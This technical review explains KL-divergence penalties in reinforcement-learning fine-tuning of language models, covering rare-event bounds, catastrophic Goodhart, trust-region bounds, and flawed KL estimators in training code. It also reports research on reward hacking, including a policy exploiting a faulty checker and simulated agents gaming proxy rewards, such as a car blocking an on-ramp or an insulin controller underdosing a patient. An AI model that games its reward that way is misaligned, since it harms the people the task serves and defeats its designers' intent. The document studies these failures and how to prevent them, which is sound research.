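A policy that diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token looks almost unchanged. At a token where the reference gives two words even odds, 0.01 nats moves the odds to about 57 to 43. Over a response of 2,000 tokens, though, it adds up to 20 nats. Making an event certain when it has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference takes 13.8 nats, which leaves 6.2 for everything else. Producing the event in 1% of responses would use less than 0.5% of the 20 nats.

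A small KL budget constrains rare events only loosely. A total of 1 nat for the whole response lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to about 9.5%, and even 0.01 nats lets it rise to 0.16%, 1,600 times its original value. The KL averages the log-ratio under the new policy, so a huge relative increase adds little to the total as long as the event stays uncommon.

The bound limits the total KL but not where in the response the change occurs. Suppose E has a probability of about one in a million under the reference. If E is one particular token appearing at a fixed position, making it certain takes 13.8 nats at that step. If E is instead a sequence of ten tokens, each with probability 1/4 under the reference, making it certain takes only 1.4 nats at each step. A cap on the KL at every step would block the first change but might permit the second.

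When an event E depends on a sum over many steps, even a strict KL cap per step may not prevent it. For example, E could be the event that the sum of 2,000 independent steps, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, passes a threshold it normally passes once in a million runs. Raising the mean at every step by an amount that uses 0.01 nats of KL per step increases the probability of E to about 94%.

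When the penalty is estimated from samples, a batch may contain no example of the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a forward-KL penalty computed on the original model's responses. If the event has probability μ under that model, a batch of B responses misses it with probability (1 − μ)^B. For a one-in-a-million event and 1,000 responses, the probability of a miss is 99.9%, so the estimated penalty carries almost no information about changes within the event. Sampling from the new policy helps once the event has become common, since 1,000 responses almost always include an event that occurs 1% of the time.

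### The limit that a bounded reward sets

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference at any one step. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divides by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses. Here exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and its average is at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference.

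The same limit applies to single tokens. Each token's ratio is z(sa)/z(s), and every desirability z lies between 1 and exp(1/β). The KL at any state is therefore at most 1/β, however rarely the policy visits it.

Whether this limit restricts anything in practice depends heavily on β. In the table, an event with reference probability one in a million earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

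| β | Largest possible increase, exp(1/β) | Probability of the event under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ times | practically 100% |

At β = 1 or above, the optimal policy stays close to the reference everywhere. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the policy's total KL from the reference cannot exceed 1/(8β²), or 0.125 nats at β = 1. The policy can multiply an event's odds by at most exp(1/β), or exp(R/β) for rewards that span a range R. With rewards between 0 and 1, the event in the table reaches even odds at β = 1/13.8, or about 0.07, and at β = 0.01 the limit is too high to matter.

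A trained policy is not the exact optimum, so it may exceed the limit at states it seldom reaches, where the penalty hardly affects the objective. A weaker guarantee covers any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective. Such a policy's reward can be at most 1 higher than the reference's, and its penalty, β times its total KL, can't exceed that gain, so its total KL is at most 1/β. At β = 0.05, this is 20 nats, the same as in the 2,000-token example.

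### Rewards with no upper limit

A learned reward model may have no maximum score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty can guarantee in that case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and find that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

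If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target expected reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof raises the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold t from its reference value p(t) to c/t, for a fixed c. It keeps relative probabilities the same among responses above the threshold and among the rest. The expected reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of responses now has a reward above t. The KL is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

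Suppose p(t) is 1/t³ and the target is a gain of 10. With a threshold of 1,000, 1% of the policy's responses must have rewards above the threshold, which requires a KL of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, only 1 in 100,000 responses must exceed it, and the KL falls to 0.0003 nats. If p(t) were exp(−t) instead, the KL would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists. If the true value is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as the KL goes to zero. The reward can then grow without limit while the responses get no better. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

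With light tails, lowering β raises the expected true value without bound if the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the result can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. In one counterexample, the error varies only for responses of middling value and is zero for the rest, and selecting for ever higher reward ends up selecting middling responses.

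Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores from the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out worse cases, but catastrophic Goodhart looks unlikely for these models.

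A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tail problem, and an automatic checker that returns 0 or 1 is bounded. The reward can still be wrong. The reference might never solve a problem correctly but have a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit that passes the checker. The table above then applies, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy uses the exploit 99.8% of the time. Clipping an unbounded reward can also distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward would give it no incentive to avoid huge losses.

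### Guarantees for a single update

Trust regions for individual updates address a different problem. An algorithm has responses from the old policy and must estimate from them how much better the new policy would do. Let ρₜ be the new probability of token t divided by its old one. The exact improvement in expected reward is the old policy's average of

R · ( ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T − 1 ),

where R is the reward and T the number of tokens. A product of thousands of ratios fluctuates wildly, so algorithms average R · Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) instead. This estimate treats each token's change separately and leaves out the effect of earlier changes on which states come later.

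If δ is the largest KL between the two policies at any state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the error over T tokens is T · (T − 1) · δ. The bound grows with the square of T, as does the number of pairs of an earlier and a later token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it for 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, a change that would move a 50% probability only to about 50.7%. The bound is 1,677, while the largest possible reward is 1. To bring the bound down to 1, δ would have to be about 0.00000006.

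Schulman and colleagues had already encountered the problem on shorter tasks. The penalty coefficient their theory recommended would have made the updates very small, so they switched to a constraint that allowed larger ones.

Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds. One uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation between two distributions (the amount of probability that moves from some outcomes to others) to the square root of half their KL. KL adds up along a response, so the shift in the distribution of states grows only with the square root of the number of tokens so far, and the error bound falls to 35. Another bound also uses the total KL over the response, which they set at 0.01 nats, and gives 8.2. The smallest bound, 4.1, requires further assumptions about total variation.

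The paper describes the resulting guarantee as non-vacuous. However, the estimated improvement would have to exceed 4.1 to prove that the policy improved, and the true improvement cannot exceed the maximum reward of 1.

All these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any state, and Li and colleagues prove that the average cannot replace it. Suppose two policies differ in only one state, which the old policy reaches with probability p, and their KL there is 1 nat. The total KL is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the maximum stays at 1. A small extension shows that the total alone cannot bound the maximum. If the KL in that state is K and the old policy reaches it with probability D/K, the total is D for any K above D.

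Qi and colleagues offer a bound that uses an average instead. If no reward exceeds ξ in size, the true improvement is at least the estimate minus 4ξD̄, where D̄ is the expected sum of the total variation at each token. This avoids the factor of length squared. But each token contributes at most 2ξ times its total variation to the estimate, so the estimate can't exceed 2ξD̄, and the lower bound is negative whenever the policy changes. The bound therefore limits how much worse an update can make the policy, but it can't be used to show that the update improves it.

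### Replacements for clipping

The evidence for the new methods is therefore mainly experimental. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), proposed by Qi and colleagues, measures the divergence at the state instead of clipping the sampled token's ratio. It ignores a token's update when the divergence is above a threshold and the update would increase it further. The version that needs the least computation uses only the change in the sampled token's own probability. With a threshold of 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01 can still be updated in either direction, but if its probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80, updates that would lower it further are ignored.

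In one test, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve at least some of the time. Methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. The researchers also took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that had cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a poor response. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilize training.

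Once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, DPPO stops pushing it further but does not pull it back. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace this cutoff with a weight that falls smoothly as the probability moves away, reaches zero at the threshold, and turns negative beyond it, which pushes the probability back. They also found that ordinary KL and total variation penalties on each update could do worse, because the penalties' gradients again depend on the probability ratio.

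Trust Region Masking discards a whole response if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that ignoring only those tokens is not enough, because the two policies still differ just as much there. The policies can differ even without an update, because the software for generating responses and the software for training round numbers differently. In a model that routes each token to a few specialized subnetworks, a rounding difference can change the route and drop a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

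The paper's error bound applies only if the KL is below the threshold at every state the old policy can reach, in which case the mask removes nothing. The mask therefore does not create the guarantee, but it can show when many responses fail the test and protect against a few extreme ones. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably on math problems with a threshold of 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the 4,096-token calculation. The mask also discards long responses more often. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit, it keeps about 95% of 500-token responses but only 66% of 4,096-token responses.

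TROLL comes closest to enforcing a cap, and in its tests on math problems it usually raised success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points over clipping. But the projected distribution exists only inside the training objective. The model's own output can still exceed the cap, so the algorithm adds a term that pulls it toward the projection.

### From the previous policy to a fixed reference

The error bounds for updates do not apply to a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. They limit the error in estimating a new policy's reward from another policy's responses, and the penalty involves no such estimate. The figure of 1,677 therefore does not measure how far a penalized policy can drift, and a tighter bound would not turn the penalty into a trust region.

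The gap between average and maximum carries over, because the proof requires only two policies and a state that one of them rarely reaches. Under the reverse KL, that one is the new policy. Pinsker's inequality also applies to any two policies, so a total KL of D can change the probability of any event by at most √(D/2). A total of 0.02 nats over a whole response therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it no longer restricts the change.

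After many updates, the KL from the reference can exceed the sum of the KLs of the separate updates. This is possible because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes. Suppose each of 100 updates shifts the mean of a normal distribution in the same direction, with a KL of 0.001 nats per update. These KLs sum to 0.1 nats, but the KL between the last distribution and the first is 10 nats, because KL grows with the square of the shift.

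TROLL's projection formula would also work with a fixed reference in place of the previous policy. With a KL cap of 0.05 nats, a token with a reference probability of one in a million could rise to at most 0.64%. The cap would limit an unlikely token equally whether it was correct or harmful, and it would apply only at states in the training batches.

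## Whether training code applies the intended penalty

The optimal policies and limits described so far apply to one objective, expected reward minus β times total KL. Training code can only approximate this objective. It estimates the KL from tokens the model samples, then uses the estimate to update the weights. Even when the estimate is correct on average, it can change the weights in the wrong way or have no systematic effect on them. Some widely used implementations have this fault, so a run with a KL penalty in its settings can be optimizing a different objective.

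### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Computing total KL exactly would require summing over every possible response. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and even the smaller size allows about 17 billion two-token responses. Computing the KL at a single state is feasible because it only requires summing over the vocabulary, but doing so at every position would mean storing both models' probabilities for every vocabulary entry. Most code instead stores two numbers per position, the probabilities that the two models gave to the token that was written.

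Let w be the reference's probability for that token divided by the new policy's. Three estimators are in common use, under names that come from a blog post by John Schulman:

- k1 = −ln w
- k2 = ½ · (ln w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − ln w

In the earlier "Yes"/"No" example, fine-tuning moved the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to even odds, a KL of 0.51 nats. The estimators give these values:

| Estimator | If the token is "Yes" | If the token is "No" | Average |
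|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

k1 is the log-ratio itself. k3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero under the new policy, so k3 has the same average as k1. It is never negative, and its values usually lie closer together, so a small sample gives a better estimate. k2 has the wrong average, though the error shrinks as the two policies become more alike.

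The advantage of k3 disappears when the reference often produces outcomes that the new policy almost never does. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 samples to estimate the KL from a narrow normal distribution to one five times as wide. The true value was 1.13. In four trials, k1 gave 1.13 each time, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98 because its average depends mostly on rare samples with very large values of w.

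### The gradient of an estimate

Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and a good estimate of a quantity may have a poor gradient. If f is any quantity averaged over tokens that the policy π picks, then

∇ E[f] = E[∇f] + E[f · ∇ln π].

The term E[∇f] reflects how f changes for a given token, and E[f · ∇ln π] reflects how the policy's choice of tokens changes. Automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to compute gradients, treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it produces only E[∇f].

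Developers put the KL estimate, f, in either the loss (the function that training minimizes) or the reward. If it goes in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate, which gives E[∇f]. If it goes in the reward, the code subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number. The reinforcement learning update then multiplies that number by ∇ln π, which gives E[f · ∇ln π]. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that each placement generally supplies only part of the gradient.

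The gradient of k1 is ∇ln π, and its average under the policy is Σ π · ∇ln π = ∇ Σ π = 0, because probabilities sum to 1. Since this part of the KL gradient is zero, using k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient, while using it in the loss adds only noise.

### How an early token affects the later penalty

A response has many tokens, and changing an early one also changes which states come later. Write ρₜ for the log-ratio of the token at position t, and gₜ for ∇ln π(yₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes that token more likely. Both quantities add up along a response, so the gradient of the total KL is the average of

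(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

Multiplying this out gives a term for every pair of positions. The terms that pair gₜ with an earlier log-ratio average to zero. The text before position t fixes the earlier log-ratios, and gₜ averages to zero over the next token. What remains is

∇KL = E[ Σₜ gₜ · (ρₜ + ρₜ₊₁ + … + ρ_T) ].

Each token's weight is its own log-ratio plus the log-ratios of all later tokens. On average, those later log-ratios sum to the KL that the policy will accumulate after choosing that token.

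Many implementations compute a loss at each token and sum the losses. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that even with a correct gradient at each token, this keeps only the local terms gₜ · ρₜ. Such a loss penalizes disagreement with the reference policy in the states the policy reaches, but does not discourage the policy from reaching states where the two disagree.

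Suppose the reference begins a response with A or B at even odds, and the new policy picks B 60% of the time. After A, the two models agree. After B, the reference writes a certain word 5% of the time and the new policy writes it 95% of the time, a KL of 2.65 nats. The KL is 0.02 nats at the first token and 0.02 + 0.6 × 2.65 = 1.61 nats in total. Raising the probability of B by one percentage point would add about 0.004 nats at the first token and 0.027 at the second. A token-level loss omits the 0.027 from the gradient for the choice between A and B.

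Suppose responses beginning with B earn 0.3 more reward on average, β is 0.1, and behavior at the second token stays fixed. The best policy under the full penalty picks B 59% of the time, while a policy trained with the token-level loss would settle at 95%.

The omission also changes how a policy divides its departure from the reference among the steps. In the earlier three-step example, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 picks the better method, A, 46% of the time. With a token-level penalty, training would settle at 13%, close to the reference's 10%. The last step would change as much as before, so both methods would end with the right answer more than 94% of the time, and choosing A would gain little reward. The other reason to choose A is that correcting the answer after B adds 1.96 nats of KL, but the token-level penalty does not count this against choosing B. The resulting policy has a higher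 total KL than the optimum (1.74 nats against 1.58) and is right less often (95% against 97%).

### What each implementation optimizes

Code that puts k1 in the reward follows the gradient of the intended objective if the samples come from the current policy and each token's update includes the log-ratios of later tokens. Early RLHF systems used this form.

Putting k2 in the loss can have the same effect as putting k1 in the reward, because the derivative of ½ρ² is ρ times the derivative of ρ, which gives each sample the same weight. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence when the whole response is treated as a single action. If code instead squares each token's log-ratio separately and sums the squares, the gradient contains only the local terms.

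Using k3 in the loss became common with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The gradient of k3 weights each token by 1 − w. Averaged over the tokens the new policy samples at a state, it equals the gradient of the *forward* KL at that state. However, the states still come from the new policy, whereas total forward KL would take them from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that using k3 in the loss does not follow even part of the gradient of total forward or reverse KL.

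For a single choice, the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty gives each option the probability β · π₀ / (λ − r), where r is the option's reward and the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy can be far from the reverse KL optimum. The table compares the two for the earlier one-in-a-million event, which earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0.

| β | Probability of the event under a reverse KL penalty | Under a forward KL penalty |
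|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 in a million | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |

Raising this event to even odds adds 6.2 nats to the reverse KL but only 0.69 to the forward KL. The forward KL averages under the reference, which almost never produces the event, so it depends almost entirely on how much probability everything else has lost. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to even odds would also add 0.69 nats. The earlier limit of exp(1/β) on how much the optimal policy can multiply any response's probability therefore doesn't apply under the forward KL. At β = 0.5 that limit would be 7.4, but here the probability rises 500,000-fold. The table gives the best policy under each penalty, and training can approach that policy only if the event appears in the samples.

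The forward penalty is strong in the opposite case, when text that the reference favors has become unlikely under the policy. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001. Sampling it once gives a weight of −6.2 with k1 in the reward and −499 with k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues warn that such samples can make updates explode.

Placing k3 in the reward is worse. k3 is positive whether a token's probability has risen or fallen, so subtracting it from the reward can make a token that has become too rare even rarer. Including the estimate in both the reward and the loss avoids this and restores the full gradient for both k1 and k3.

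Where the penalty is placed can also change its strength. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. When the penalty is in the loss, this has the same effect on the trade-off between reward and divergence as multiplying β by the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time and 0.24 on one it solves one time in sixteen, so the effective penalty is about half as strong on the harder problem. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the reward and the penalty before scaling, which preserves the intended trade-off.

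### Results with fresh samples

The clearest way to test for a missing penalty is to set β high and see whether it restrains the model. Liu and colleagues trained math-focused Qwen2.5 models with β = 0.5, using each estimator in the loss in separate runs. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores in percent.

| Training | Math benchmarks | General reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
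| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

With k1 in the loss, the model scored about the same as the model trained without a penalty, and late in training it drifted further from the reference than that model did. With k2 or k3, the penalty prevented much of the gain in scores. At the same β, k2 kept the model closer to the reference than k3 did but scored slightly lower. The 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with average math scores near 31 without a penalty or with k1, and 24 with k2 or k3.

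Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Noise from k1 in the loss destabilized Llama's training at every β they tried except 0.1, and Qwen's at β = 1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward led to better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on math tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. In another test with Qwen, at β = 0.1, the researchers put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the correct gradient matters more than the choice between k1 and k3.

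These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β can restrain a model to different degrees in different implementations, so part of the difference in scores may reflect the strength of the penalty. Raising β lowered scores with either form of the penalty, and in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model trained without any KL penalty did best. Shah and colleagues also measured forward KL and how random the models' output was during training, but neither explained the gap in scores.

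Tang and Munos instead compared how much reward the models gained for a given total KL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 MATH training problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a version with the correct reverse KL gradient gained nearly the same reward at a given KL. Only k1 in the loss clearly needed a higher KL to reach the same reward.

The researchers attribute this to the model staying close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to behave alike, as Zucchet and Linderman's result would predict. The terms that a token-level loss omits also shrink quickly as the policies converge. Halving every log-ratio halves a token's local weight but cuts the future KL to about a quarter. However, the future KL adds up over all the remaining tokens, so it grows with response length, and a low KL per token is not enough to make the two versions equivalent.

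The low-KL explanation fits Shah and colleagues' results less well. Their penalty coefficients were at least 50 times as large, which should have kept the policies closer to the reference and made the implementations more alike.

To study a large divergence, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on responses that the smaller model wrote. The objective contained no reward, only the KL between the two. With k3 in the loss, the total KL hardly fell. A correct local gradient reduced it, the full gradient reduced it faster, and reducing the noise in the full gradient helped further. This experiment shows the difference most directly, but models in reward training start out identical to their reference, and few end up as far from it as these two models were from each other.

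### Samples from an older policy

The gradient formulas hold for samples drawn from the current policy. But developers often make several updates on one batch, or generate responses on some machines while training on others. The samples then come from an older policy, and each needs an *importance weight*, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one.

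PPO applies this weight automatically to a penalty in the reward, because it multiplies the whole reward signal by the probability ratio. Liu and colleagues report that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the weight, which biases the gradient even if the estimator is correct. The exact weight for a whole response is again a product of token ratios, which is too noisy to use. According to Shah and colleagues, implementations with the penalty in the reward therefore use a separate ratio for each token. They credit Yifan Zhang and colleagues with showing that such ratios can correct the gradient of per-token KL. The gradient of total KL remains biased.

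The correction can also change which penalty the code applies. Zhang and Ba show that multiplying k3 by the probability ratio, and differentiating through the ratio as well, turns the forward KL gradient into a reverse KL gradient at each token. If the code treats the ratio as a constant, the penalty remains forward KL, even though the formula is the same.

A KL penalty can keep such training stable even if its gradient is not the exact gradient of total KL. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with samples that lagged behind the policy by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates. At β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable. Training became unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. None of the implementations had an exact gradient for total KL.

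### Token-level penalties and a moving reference

Some researchers prefer the local gradient even though it doesn't match the standard objective. Zhang and Ba argue that in reasoning tasks, where responses are long and rewards are reliable, the full gradient penalizes each token for too much later divergence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. WARP, an earlier method that penalizes whole responses, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% for their method, which uses a token-level penalty.

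WARP is a different algorithm, so the full gradient may not be the only cause of its low score. PPO, which normally puts k1 in the reward, scored 30.3%, close to GRPO's score. A cleaner test would change only whether the later log-ratios count.

The same study also found that a model can score higher when its gradient does not match the stated objective. Zhang and Ba developed an estimator that computes the KL exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and samples one token to represent the rest. A simple version has a biased gradient, which also moves probability from the likely tokens to the unlikely ones. With a reverse KL penalty, the biased version scored 42.5% and the corrected one 36.4%, probably because the bias kept the model's output more varied.

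The method also replaces the fixed reference with an *EMA anchor*, an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights. In the recommended setting, the anchor moves 1% of the way toward the current policy every ten updates. Using this anchor was the main difference between GRPO, which scored 31.2%, and the version above that scored 34.8%. In a separate test on six math datasets, the full method raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 50.3% to 52.8%.

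If the anchor moves during training, the penalty can limit how fast the policy drifts while still letting it move further from the original model. Zhang and Ba analyze a simplified case in which the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction. The gap between the policy and the anchor settles at a constant size, but the policy can keep moving because the anchor follows it.

### Which runs the theory describes

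The control-theory optimum describes the goal of a run only if the reference is fixed and the code follows the gradient of total reverse KL. The code follows this gradient when k1 is in the reward and the samples are fresh. When k1 is in the loss, the run has no effective penalty at any value of β. When k3 is in the loss, as in GRPO, the penalty has an effect, but it does much less to keep very unlikely text unlikely and does not count the later divergence that an early choice leads to.

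Tang and Munos found penalties with these mistakes in two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k1 in the reward in three other libraries. Two runs with the same β may have different optimal policies if they differ in the estimator, its placement or the treatment of older samples, and a paper that reports only β leaves out these details.

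## Small changes per step and large changes in outcome in simulated environments

A policy that stays close to its reference at every step can still produce very different outcomes, even when the training code follows the intended gradient. This is easier to study in simulated environments, because researchers can record every state an agent visits and measure outcomes that the training reward leaves out.

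### Departures at junctions

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reach goals in mazes, with a new goal in each episode. Their objective was the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the agent's policy, which takes the goal as an input, and a default policy, which does not. The default is the agent's policy averaged over all possible goals. Departing from it improves the objective only where knowing the goal increases the reward by more than the penalty. The researchers call these places "decision states".

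In a T-shaped maze, for example, the agent starts at the foot of the T, and the goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar. Both goals require the same moves along the stem, so the agent matches the default policy and the KL there is 0. If the two goals are equally likely, the default policy turns each way half the time at the junction. An agent that always turns toward the goal diverges from it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at that step. This is also the total KL for the episode, regardless of the stem's length.

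Goyal and colleagues penalized an upper bound on this KL, based on how much information about the goal passes through a bottleneck inside the network. In one experiment, in a maze modeled on Pac-Man, the agent received a planning module's summary of simulated futures instead of the goal. The agent used the summary only near junctions.

The penalty also helped agents in mazes larger than those they had trained in. After training in mazes with two rooms, agents with the penalty solved almost all mazes with ten small rooms, while ordinary agents solved fewer than half. In another task, agents had to find an object in one of nine rooms. In the largest rooms, agents with the penalty succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 24% for the same network with β set to 0.

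The concentration at junctions fits the variance formula from KL control, which predicts the most change where the reference is undecided and the choice matters. But the design favors this result because the default changes during training. It learns any habit that helps with every goal, such as following walls, and the habit then adds no KL. Fine-tuning a language model normally uses a fixed reference, which does not learn new habits. If a fixed reference in the T-maze stepped forward only half the time, an agent that always stepped forward would add 0.69 nats at every step of the stem. A ten-step stem would then account for 6.9 of the total 7.6 nats.

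### Five environments with flawed rewards

Small changes at every step are easier to miss than a large change at a junction, which shows up clearly in the KL at that step. The small changes matter most when their effects add up in the environment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan studied this problem in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) using *proxy rewards*, which stand in for a true objective that designers can't specify exactly. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing the proxy until the true reward falls below the reference policy's.

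They used five environments:

- **Traffic.** The policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes and the proxy favors high average speed. Without a penalty, a car stops on the on-ramp forever, which keeps the highway fast and strands everyone behind it.
- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
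- **Glucose.** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the price of insulin first.
- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.
- **Chatbot.** A 1.4-billion-parameter language model trains on scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model plays the part of the true reward.

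The researchers compared two kinds of penalty. An action-level penalty, as in standard fine-tuning, compares the new and old policies' action probabilities in each state the new policy visits. An occupancy penalty compares their *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states or state-action pairs they visit. Each kind of penalty used either KL or chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1.

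The experiments tested each penalty at between 7 and 14 strengths, with five random seeds per strength. The table gives the median true reward at each penalty's best strength (higher is better), with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
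| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

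The difference is clearest in glucose control, where the reference policy scored −72.6. The weakest action-level KL penalty left the score at −598. Stronger penalties raised it, but none of the 14 strengths tested improved on the reference policy. With a χ² penalty on state-action occupancy, the score reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Most of this gain came from penalizing occupancy rather than from choosing χ² over KL, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9.

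Action-level penalties did work in the traffic environment, where the best occupancy penalty was only slightly better and the χ² penalty on states alone was much worse. A small change in the penalty's strength could have a large effect on the score. Raising the coefficient of the action-level KL penalty from 0.0001 to 0.00025 changed the median score from −45.7 to −1.33.

In these comparisons, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best regularization strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. They also tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. This setup is good for testing remedies and seeing the mechanism clearly, but it doesn't show how often the same failure occurs in frontier training.

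### How slightly less insulin becomes a large change

Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy whose insulin doses have nearly the same distribution as the reference policy's. It tends to give slightly less insulin because the proxy rewards saving money. Glucose depends on many past doses, so the shortfalls add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The action-level penalty compares only the doses, while an occupancy penalty also compares the glucose levels.

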